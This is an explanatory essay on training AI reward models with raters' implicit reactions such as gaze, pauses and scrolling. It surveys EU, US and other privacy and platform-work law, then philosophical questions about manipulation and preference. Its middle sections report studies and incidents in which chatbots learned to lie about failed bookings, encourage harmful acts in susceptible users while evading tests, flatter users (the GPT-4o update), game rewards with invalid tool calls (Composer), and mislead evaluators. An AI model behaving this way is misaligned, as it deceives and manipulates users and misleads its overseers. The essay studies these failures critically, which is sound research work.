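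Only a human may suspend an account, and the platform must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

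### A deadline that most countries missed

Under a directive, EU countries must pass their own laws, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. All but four missed it, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026), which also reports unions' warnings that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws. The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted all of these except Lithuania.

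Haász writes that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli write that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. On deadline day the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

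The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. Of the four countries where noyb filed its complaints about Outlier, only Italy met the deadline. Those complaints rely on the GDPR, which applies directly everywhere in the EU. For now, a rater in Berlin whose platform analyses their mood may also have to rely on the GDPR.

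Governments that remain late in implementing a directive risk fines. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing one on whistleblowers. Once the data rules are in national law, platforms that break them face fines up to the GDPR's upper limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### The AI Act's ban on reading emotions at work

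The EU's AI Act applies to employers of every kind. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains. The only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons.

The Commission's guidelines on the ban, published that month, don't bind courts but are the most detailed official reading so far. The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the guidelines count facial expressions, typing patterns and body movements as biometric. The GDPR uses the term more narrowly, for data that can confirm who someone is. The AI Act's ban therefore covers software that detects a rater's annoyance from their typing rhythm, but not software that detects it from the words "B is padded", because text isn't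 biometric data.

The guidelines cover intentions as well as emotions, but not physical states such as fatigue and pain. According to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*, noting an expression such as a smile is allowed, but concluding from it that the person is happy counts as emotion recognition.

The law is less clear about gaze tracking. The guidelines allow exam software to track where students look, so long as it doesn't infer their emotions. But *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists a system that monitors students' or teachers' attention as an example of a banned use. Recording that a rater looked at the third line seems permissible, but treating the look as a sign of interest, roughly as Chang and colleagues did with their classifier, is riskier.

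HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the guidelines also allow emotion recognition for personal training if the human resources department doesn't see the data and the data can't affect assessment or promotion. "Training" here means coaching the worker, such as on how to speak to customers, so the exception is little help to a company that wants to train a chatbot.

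A developer is more likely to be exempt under the exclusion for research and development, since the act doesn't cover work on an AI system before it reaches the market or goes into service. However, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the guidelines also count in-house development as putting a system into service, and calls for clarification. The exclusion would fit a single experiment better than a classifier that a vendor runs on its raters every working day.

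In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act, adding two bans to the article that contains the workplace ban, one on AI-generated sexual images of real people and one on child sexual abuse material. The ban on sexual images applies only if the person hasn't consented. Lawmakers evidently knew how to write a consent exception, but they left the workplace ban without one.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since August 2025, but by early 2026 none had announced any action under it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

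### Four traces under three laws

The table assumes that a platform in the EU records its raters and uses each trace to estimate how strongly they prefer an answer.

| Trace | Platform Work Directive | AI Act's emotion ban | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | Unsettled | Probably outside it, as a single duration is hardly biometric | Possible under legitimate interests |
| Cursor path | Unsettled; banned if used to infer frustration | Possibly biometric; banned if used to infer emotion | Possible, but harder to justify |
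| Webcam gaze | Unsettled; banned if used to infer disability | Tracking allowed; inferring interest is risky | Hard to show necessity |
| Facial expression | Banned if used to infer emotion | Noting a smile allowed; inferring pleasure banned | Very hard to show necessity |

The "unsettled" entries depend on whether preference strength is a psychological state. No court or regulator is known to have decided this.

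In everyday language, wanting something badly is plainly a psychological state, and the drift-diffusion model comes from psychology. Article 7 covers "emotional or psychological" states, so "psychological" presumably includes some states that "emotional" does not.

But on that reading, a click on answer A would also count as data on a psychological state, so platforms in the EU could not ask people which answer they prefer, or even store the comment "B annoyed me". The lawmakers wanted to improve crowdwork, so they are unlikely to have banned a common form of it without saying so.

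A regulator could avoid this result by separating what raters report from what a platform infers about them. A click is mainly information about the answers, whereas an estimate of how torn the rater felt is information about the rater. Article 7 only partly supports this distinction, because one clause bans inferring a psychological state but another bans processing any data on such a state, however the platform obtained the data.

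Correcting for hurried raters could weaken a developer's legal position, because the developer would have to estimate each rater's decision boundary. That estimate describes only the rater, so it is harder to defend than an estimate of preference strength. A developer might therefore have to choose between a fairer reward model and a safer legal position. Estimating one boundary for a whole group of raters would be a reasonable compromise, though less accurate.

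The AI Act also makes it hard to separate preferences from emotions, because its recitals give satisfaction and amusement as examples of emotions, and being satisfied with an answer is close to preferring it. Suppose a developer feeds raw video into a reward model that outputs only a score for each answer. If the model scores answers higher because raters smiled at them, it uses the smile in much the way the ban was meant to prevent, even if the developer says that no part of the system labels anyone as happy. A regulator would have reason to look at how the system uses raters' faces as well as what its outputs are called.

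### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on workplace privacy, and most state laws require only notice or a signature. The best known, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, requires written permission before a company collects fingerprints, voiceprints, or scans of an iris, retina, hand or face. Individuals can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted recklessly or intentionally.

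At work, however, the act accepts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment, the kind of agreement European regulators distrust most. One rule in the act applies even when people consent. It forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from people's biometric data. A vendor that sold scans of its raters' faces to an AI developer might break this rule.

The Illinois act doesn't cover response times or cursor paths. It might cover webcam gaze data if the software maps the face to find the eyes, but a federal appeals court held in 2024 that the act doesn't cover face data that can't identify anyone.

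Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. These laws could affect a company that records brain signals, although Colorado's mostly excludes people at work. California's definition excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so a guess about someone's thoughts based on how they use a mouse wouldn't count as neural data.

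New York, Connecticut and Delaware require employers to tell staff about electronic monitoring. In New York, new employees must acknowledge the notice, but they have no right to refuse the monitoring, and freelancers may not be covered. American workers have sometimes done better by bargaining, as Accenture's writers did.

### Raters in Kenya, India and the Philippines

The Platform Work Directive doesn't cover a rater in Nairobi who works for an American company, because the work doesn't take place in the EU. The GDPR could protect them if an office in the EU controlled the data, since the regulation then applies wherever the person lives. Otherwise they depend mainly on Kenyan law.

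Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 resembles the GDPR. When a company relies on consent, the Act requires it to be free and specific, and it covers foreign companies that process data about people in Kenya. But the regulator's maximum fine is 5 million shillings (roughly $40,000) or 1% of turnover, whichever is lower, which is a small sum for a large AI company. Lawsuits may be a bigger threat. In 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that content moderators employed by a contractor could sue Meta in Kenya.

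The Philippines has had a data privacy act since 2012, with a similar consent rule and its own regulator. The act covers some foreign companies, such as those that made a contract in the country. India passed its law in 2023, but most of companies' duties under it don't begin until May 2027. Even then, employers will be able to process some data for employment purposes without consent. None of these countries has an equivalent of the EU's bans on inferring workers' emotions.

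Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify a new treaty on platform work from the UN's International Labour Organization. They say the treaty would set a global minimum standard, but it will bind only the countries that ratify it.

Until then, vendors can avoid European law by recording raters elsewhere, much as Meta recorded its American staff but exempted its European staff. If many vendors did this, reward models would learn how strong people's preferences are mainly from raters in countries that allow the recording, while Europeans' judgements would enter training only as clicks.

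## How a model trained on reactions can come to manipulate people

Consent and privacy law protect the people a vendor records but do little for those who later use the chatbot. If training rewards answers for the reactions they get, the chatbot can learn to produce those reactions without the quality that used to cause them, and some ways of doing this are manipulative.

### What counts as manipulation

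Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing a person's deliberation or exploiting weaknesses in it, rather than by giving reasons. Philosophers haven't agreed on a definition, so this is a working one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts most proposed definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

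Suppose a chatbot answers the question about the wool rug by first saying that a product found in most homes will ruin wool, and promising to name it. It then spends a paragraph explaining why wool stains so badly before naming the product, which is bleach. The advice to blot the wine and rinse with cold water comes only in the last line. Every sentence is true, but the reader spends a minute and a half on the answer while the wine soaks in.

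| Account | What makes an influence manipulative | Does the rug answer qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason, taken strictly | It produces behaviour without any deliberation | No, the reader decides to keep reading |
| Hidden influence | The person doesn't notice it and couldn't easily do so | Perhaps; people know cliffhangers, but don't expect them in cleaning advice |
| Trickery | It causes a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention | Yes, it holds attention on what matters least |
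| Pressure | It makes refusal costly, short of coercion | Hardly |
| Negligence | The influencer disregards whether the method reveals good reasons | Yes, if the developer rewarded lingering and never asked why people linger |

The hidden-influence account comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019). It fits a lot of online influence, but people also call nagging and guilt trips manipulative, and those are obvious. The trickery account explains the rug answer better. Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that attention, like belief, can fall short of an ideal, for example when someone focuses too much on things that matter little to the choice. Nothing in the rug answer is false, but it misdirects the reader's attention.

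Crime writers also withhold the important fact until the end, and readers buy their books for the suspense. Whether suspense is manipulative therefore depends partly on what the reader wanted, which a log of their scrolling doesn't record.

This effect can arise without anyone intending it. Some philosophers would therefore not call it manipulation, while others deny that manipulation requires intent. Michael Klenk's negligence account (2022) is useful for AI training because it focuses on the developer, who could have checked how the model was getting its reward.

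### From a reaction to a manipulative answer

The process takes five steps:

1. In the training data, people tend to read further into answers they like.
2. The reward model therefore learns to score an answer higher if people are likely to read it to the end.
3. The chatbot writes many new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
4. Some of these score well because they are interesting, and others because they are confusing or withhold the point.
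5. Training reinforces both kinds, and favours whichever the chatbot can produce more easily.

Other reactions can go wrong in the same way. If the reward model treats a fast click as a strong preference, training will favour answers that get an instant click, perhaps through a confident first line. If it rewards visible pleasure, training will favour answers that praise the rater. Goodhart's law applies here as it does when raters game a measure, but the chatbot's behaviour changes instead of the raters'.

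To see how far this can go, suppose the reward is simply the share of readers who reach the end of an answer. The chatbot has two ways of answering the rug question, with the same facts in a different order:

| | Method first | Method last |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who reach the end | 40 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Readers who learn how to treat the stain | 95 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

Most people who get the method in the first line stop reading and go to deal with the rug, which the reward counts as failure. When the method comes last, a quarter of readers give up before they reach it, but the answer still scores 0.75, compared with 0.40 when the method comes first.

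If β is the strength of RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, the fully trained odds are

new odds = old odds × exp(difference in reward / β).

Suppose the original chatbot put the method last only 1% of the time. With β = 0.1, the trained chatbot does so 25% of the time, and with β = 0.05, 92% of the time. In the second case, the average reward rises from 0.40 to 0.72, so a developer who looked only at the reward would think the training had succeeded, but the number of readers who learn how to treat the stain falls from 95 in 100 to 77 in 100.

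The classifier built by Chang and colleagues also treats longer reading as a sign of liking, but their experiment gave the models little chance to learn to exploit this. They trained their models once, on answers that workers had already read, so the models couldn't try out suspense on new readers. The risk is greater if a developer builds a second model that predicts readers' reactions from the text alone, because it can score millions of answers that nobody has read. It is also greater if the developer keeps showing new answers to new readers and training on the results.

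### What training on simulated users produced

Nobody is known to have trained a chatbot on raters' pauses or gaze and then tested it for manipulation. The closest experiments mostly use feedback that people give on purpose.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by language models. After each round of conversations, training pushed the chatbot towards replies rated thumbs-up and away from those rated thumbs-down.

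The chatbot was trained in four settings. In the first, users asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. Users rated the chatbot badly if it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In the second, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and it learned to encourage them. In the third, users asked for advice about risky actions, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, it learned to agree with extreme political views. The original chatbot had been almost entirely harmless in most of these settings, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

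In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only 2% of users susceptible, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible. Standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that set off the behaviour.

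Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples until they made up as much as 75% of the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's test scores. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from taking the trip in ways that would be harder for a user or an auditor to catch, such as asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

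The researchers also let one trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, though it sometimes openly discussed deceiving users for their own benefit. This is weak evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its answer.

The main limitation is that the researchers designed the simulated users' weaknesses. They describe their advice setting as unrealistic, since the users always had a good experience after doing the risky thing. The experiment shows that a chatbot can learn through training to find and exploit susceptible people, if they exist and it can recognise them, but it can't show how many there are.

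Paid raters are harder to target individually. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only exploit weaknesses that many raters share. The exception is raters who write their own prompts, as Chang and colleagues' workers did, because their questions may reveal something about them.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) considers a model trained by different kinds of users that it can't tell apart. In theory, training then aims for the average over all types of user. The paper distinguishes two ways this could make a model side with people who are in the wrong. The model might endorse everyone more readily, or it might become worse at identifying who is at fault. If the first happened with raters, a minority who enjoyed flattery could make the chatbot slightly more flattering to every user.

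Models can also become more dishonest when they are trained on the reactions of simulated audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to win sales, votes and social media engagement. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 7.5% increase in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the researchers told the models to stay truthful.

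### What training on real users' reactions produced

Meta has tried something similar with real people. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when a user of Meta's chatbot would give a reply a heart. A heart is a stated judgement, because the user has to press and hold the message and then choose the heart, although the paper calls it an implicit signal.

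Before anyone trained a chatbot on it, the reward model was an excellent measure. Across ten versions of the chatbot that Meta hadn't tuned for hearts, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. The researchers then trained versions with different weights on hearts, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested each on at least a million prompts from real users:

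| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Strong weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often send a heart to end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes turn after turn, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages, and the chatbot became clearly less helpful.

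The chatbot's change in tone is more worrying than its early goodbyes, which are annoying but hardly manipulative. It became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. People may want warmth there, but Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, so it could reward a warm answer whether or not it was true. The reward model also tended to penalise justified refusals, because people seldom send a heart when they don't get what they asked for.

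A study of the mental health chatbot Ash comes closer to implicit behaviour. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) built a model for Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, that predicts what users will do next. Its 39 predictions include how much users will write, whether they will abandon the session and whether they will return within days, as well as whether they will agree or complain.

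The researchers continued 1,500 real conversations with simulated users, choosing the replies that scored best on a given combination of predictions. When they selected only for longer user messages, the simulated users wrote about three more words per message, but the share of exchanges with signs of distress rose by 2.4 percentage points. The users were ruminating, and a separate model predicted that they were also less likely to return. A chatbot that got someone seeking help to write more in this way would be exploiting a weakness.

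Rewarding agreement made the chatbot sycophantic. Signs of distress fell, but users also wrote less, so Zhu and colleagues think they were disclosing less rather than feeling better. A combination of 26 signals avoided both problems. Another combination, which penalised long messages from users, did even better on predicted return visits, but users confided less. To choose the first combination, someone had to decide that return visits weren't the only thing that mattered.

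In a live test, a version of Ash trained on the 26 signals brought more users back and increased signs of therapeutic progress. But the same signals gave a worse result when used to train a different model by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its replies grew from 116 to 253 words, and the extra text added little useful content. A reward can therefore be good enough for choosing among a few ordinary replies and still fail when the model can learn to write new ones.

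### Evaluators with too little time

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes for each answer, and 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes for each. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The researchers compared how often evaluators approved wrong answers from models before and after RLHF:

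| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward model from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. They learned to invent more plausible evidence and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the kind of simple test evaluators tended to write.

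Evaluators took about as long to reach a verdict after RLHF as before it. They used the full three minutes on passages in both cases, and averaged 558 seconds on programs after RLHF, compared with 540 before. A developer who weighted their verdicts by speed would therefore have had little reason to discount the mistaken ones.

However, the experiment has a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut each passage to under a tenth of the average passage length. In about 87% of cases, the model being trained couldn't have worked out the right answer from what was left. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could only score arguments on how good they sounded. Carroll had also helped lead the study of simulated users, which cited Wen and colleagues' results with real people as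 support.

Chandna and colleagues got the opposite result when they gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer base model. As the reward rose during training, accuracy rose too, from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of Wen and colleagues' three set-ups and did not repeat the test on people. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original study measured how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

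Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more wrong answers, which shows what can happen when a reward model can't check whether an answer is true. A reward model that receives only data on pauses and scrolling has much the same limitation. It can penalise an error only if readers notice the error and their behaviour changes in a way the model can detect.

### GPT-4o and Cursor's Composer

The best-known failure in a released product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company started withdrawing it on 28 April.

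The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also suspects changes to how the model used memory and recent data played a part. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI had some warning, as a few expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off. But the model did well on the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. The trial was a poor check on the training because both relied on users' immediate approval, which a flattering model is good at getting.

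Cursor's programming model, Composer, learns partly from whether users keep its edits. Jackson and colleagues report that with one version tested on users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. They also describe two ways Composer learned to exploit its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make invalid requests when it was likely to fail a task, so that the failure wouldn't count against it. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing the reward.

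Neither exploit manipulated users in any strong sense, though someone who answered a needless question lost a little time. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users, who are trying to get work done and will object if the model doesn't help. This argument is good when applied to programming, where broken code soon causes trouble. It is much weaker for relationship advice, where the person may never find out the advice was bad, and it doesn't apply to paid raters, who don't need the model's help with a task of their own.

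| Case | Signal | Stated or implicit | Whose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated therapy, booking and advice | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Stated | Simulated users |
| Meta's chatbot | Hearts | Stated | Users |
| Ash | Message length, leaving, returning | Implicit | Users, partly simulated |
| Ash | Agreement or complaint in a reply | Stated in passing | Users, partly simulated |
| Questions about long passages | Comparisons and verdicts | Stated | Website visitors and evaluators |
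| GPT-4o update | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Stated | Users |
| Composer | Whether an edit stays in the code | Implicit | Users |

The case against training on raters' gaze or pauses is therefore an argument by analogy. The mechanism doesn't depend on which reaction a developer rewards, but nobody knows how strong the effect would be.

### Arranging the page to get a reaction

A developer can also manipulate the raters. Suppose a company wants data showing that people prefer its chatbot to a competitor's. It could put its answers in a short box, so that raters have to scroll, and the competitor's in a tall one. The log would then record more scrolling on the company's answers, and a reward model trained to treat scrolling as a sign of interest would favour them. If the company wanted fast clicks instead, it could add a countdown clock that does nothing when it reaches zero. Raters would hurry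 because they wrongly believed their time was limited, and their speed would look like confidence in their choices.

Every page influences its readers somehow. When answers appear side by side, one has to go on the left, and IFLLM's recordings show that its position alone changes how people read it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample to the argument that, since some influence is unavoidable, a company may as well choose the influence it wants. Passengers on a crowded underground train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

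Whether a layout is ordinary design or manipulation depends mostly on its purpose. Large type and wide line spacing help raters read both answers. Randomly assigning answers to the left or right stops the effect of position from favouring one chatbot, though it doesn't remove the effect. A useful check is whether the developer could explain the layout to raters without spoiling the result. Chang and colleagues asked workers to point the mouse at what they were reading, and that request passes the check. A fake countdown fails because it would stop working as soon as raters knew it was fake.

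A developer might also create a manipulative page without meaning to. Suppose it tries a hundred layouts and keeps the one in which cursor movements best predict clicks. That layout could well be one that highlights one answer in yellow, because the cursor and the click would both follow the highlight. The cursor data would look unusually informative but show little about what raters thought of the text. Before adopting a layout, the developer should swap the positions of the two answers and check that raters still prefer the same text.

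### Whether stated ratings are any safer

Defenders of implicit signals can point out that most of the failures in the table came from stated signals. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, explains how ratings encourage flattery. A reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that mirror the user's views, and training can then punish an accurate answer because it contradicts the user. Models may also pick up some sycophancy from the text they learn from before anyone rates them.

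People's behaviour can sometimes correct their stated opinions. A programmer may thank a chatbot for some code and delete it an hour later, and the deletion is better evidence of what the code was worth. For the evaluators who had three minutes per passage, the developer could log which parts they opened, and give less weight to a verdict from someone who approved an argument without opening the part that refutes it.

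This defence works well for actions with consequences, such as keeping code in a working program, but is less convincing for gaze and reading time. Most people enjoy reading praise, so flattery might well increase both clicks and lingering, in which case neither signal would correct the other. A developer can tell raters to mark flattery down, but this wouldn't usefully stop them from enjoying it.

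The simulations with Ash come closest to a direct comparison. Neither users' agreement nor the length of their messages was a safe reward on its own, but a broader mixture of signals did better. This supports using implicit behaviour to check stated judgements.

A proper test would train copies of the same chatbot on the same readers' reactions to the same answers. One copy would learn from clicks, another from traces, and a third from clicks weighted by traces. The method and the penalty for changing would have to be the same for all three, and the researchers would need to repeat the test with weaker penalties, because manipulation may appear only when training pushes hard. They would then give the chatbots to new people and measure things that neither clicks nor traces record, such as:

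- how often people accept a planted error
- whether they manage to do what they asked about, such as getting the stain out
- what they think of the answer a week later
- whether they object once they learn why the chatbot wrote it that way.

If the copy trained on traces did worse on these measures than the copy trained on clicks, implicit signals would be the greater danger, at least for those readers and tasks. The test would also have to be large, because harm to a few people can be lost in an average. If 2% of users are susceptible, as in the simulated therapy setting, researchers would need about 10,000 people per chatbot to include 200 susceptible people.

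## Whether unreflective reactions are the right target for alignment

The proposed test judges a chatbot by what people think of its answers a week later, which assumes that later opinions are a better target than immediate reactions. A defender of reactions could reply that the first response is the honest one, and that a week gives people time to talk themselves out of it. Developers who train on pauses or gaze have to decide what to reward when someone's reaction and later opinion disagree.

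### Evidence and target

The claim that unreflective reactions, the responses people make before or without deliberating, are evidence of what people value is easily confused with the claim that AI should aim to satisfy those reactions. The first can be true without the second, just as a high temperature is evidence of infection even though cooling the thermometer wouldn't cure the patient.

Suppose a developer shows a chatbot's answers to 200 readers, of whom 100 linger, and asks everyone a week later whether the answer helped. Sixty of those who lingered say yes, as do 40 of those who didn't, so lingering is modest evidence that an answer helped. A developer who treats it only as evidence would set the reward at 0.6 when a reader lingers and 0.4 when they don't, which is the estimated probability that the reader will later say yes. A developer who treats lingering as the target would instead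 set the rewards at 1 and 0.

Now the chatbot learns to write suspensefully, so that 95 of 100 readers linger but only 30 say a week later that the answer helped. The average reward for lingering rises from 0.5 to 0.95. The reward meant to estimate helpfulness also rises, from 0.5 to 0.59, because it still relies on the old survey. Only a new survey would show that lingering no longer predicts helpfulness as it did. A developer who wants to use reactions as evidence therefore has to keep surveying readers as the chatbot changes, because training hard on the results of a single survey ends up optimising for the reaction itself.

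Chang and colleagues relied only on the evidence claim when they built their classifier, because they used workers' stated choices to decide what each movement meant. But a company could run such a classifier on millions of users without asking them anything. It would then be treating reactions as the target, even if its engineers believed otherwise.

### The case for reactions

The argument for training AI to satisfy reactions goes roughly like this:

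1. Politeness, rationalisation and the vendor's guidelines distort stated judgements.
2. Reactions pass through fewer of these filters.
3. Reactions show how strongly people feel, which a single choice doesn't, and a fair average of many people's interests has to take strength into account.
4. So developers should train AI to satisfy reactions.

There is good evidence for the first premise. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, and nobody gave its position as a reason. Similarly, a rater may type "B is padded" because the guidelines warn against padding, when something else put them off.

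Stated ratings also reflect factors unrelated to the text. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that people rated a chatbot's answers as more thoughtful after waiting 9 to 20 seconds than after waiting 2.

Neither result does much to support the second premise. The shoppers' explanations were wrong, but position had also swayed their choices without their noticing. Similarly, someone who waits 20 seconds for an answer presumably starts reading it with a better first impression. Guidelines can remove a bias as well as add one. If they tell raters to mark down flattery, the raters' stated judgements may be fairer than their reactions.

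A better argument for reactions comes from an experiment that Timothy Wilson and colleagues published in 1993. Students chose a poster to take home, and some first had to think about their reasons for liking each one. These students chose a different kind of poster from the others and were less satisfied with it three weeks later. Thinking about reasons can evidently make a choice worse, but the researchers judged the choices by what the students said after three weeks. The experiment therefore supports using a quick reaction to predict someone's later opinion, and gives no reason to favour the reaction when the two conflict.

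The third premise is the argument Echenique and colleagues make for response times. It shares their method's main weakness, that a cautious person can seem to care less about everything.

People's considered ratings can also provide information about how strongly they prefer an answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants said whether one answer was "much" or "slightly" better than another. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, and 58.6% if they had called it slightly better. Ten people is a small sample, but their considered ratings of strength seem to have been informative.

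The strength of an impulse can also differ from the importance of its cause. A rater may recoil at once from a photograph of a spider in an answer about medicines but take a minute to notice that the dose is wrong, even though the same rater would say the dose matters more. The economist John Harsanyi, who gave utilitarian averaging one of its best-known mathematical defences, proposed in 1977 to count the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and reasoned carefully, rather than their impulses. He also proposed to leave out preferences based on sadism or envy.

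Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the premises concern how well reactions reveal something else. The argument needs a further claim. Hedonism, the view that pleasure is all that matters, wouldn't be enough, because a hedonist should also treat a smile as evidence of pleasure, and would count a chatbot that produced smiles without pleasure as a failure. A pause or a glance is a poor target on any plausible theory of what is good for people. The serious disagreement is about whether developers should use such reactions to estimate people's momentary feelings or their reflective judgements, meaning what they would say after adequate time, information and thought.

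### Why reflective judgement might have more authority

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people, unlike most animals, have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. An addict may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. If the addict takes the drug, they satisfy a desire they would rather not have. A chatbot that satisfies a desire its user would rather not have would similarly be working against the user.

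Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have more authority than a first-order one. Someone who wants to be rid of a habit might also want to stop wanting that. Even without proving that the higher desire is better, Frankfurt's distinction shows that "give people what they want" is an incomplete instruction when a person's wants conflict, and that a log of their reactions contains only one side of the conflict.

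Other philosophers define a person's good by what that person would want if they knew more. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would want you, as you actually are, to want it. In his example, a traveller who feels ill craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. His informed self would want him to want clear fluids instead. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt applied the test to the person's own desires. He called a desire rational if it would survive the person repeatedly and vividly picturing the relevant facts.

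The usual problem with such ideal advisers is that nobody can consult them. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a version of you who knew every relevant fact and had every relevant experience might be too unlike you to speak for you. In practice, a developer who claims to know what its users would want if they were wiser may also substitute its own opinions. A more modest adviser, who can be consulted, is the same person after they have tried the advice on the rug.

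The economist Amartya Sen also criticised the idea of inferring preferences from behaviour. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he tells of two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains, but admits that he would have taken the small one himself. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the apple he would have chosen. The reply is absurd because the first boy would have chosen the small apple out of manners. Sen argues that choices can express commitments as well as tastes, and that an observer can't tell which without knowing the motive.

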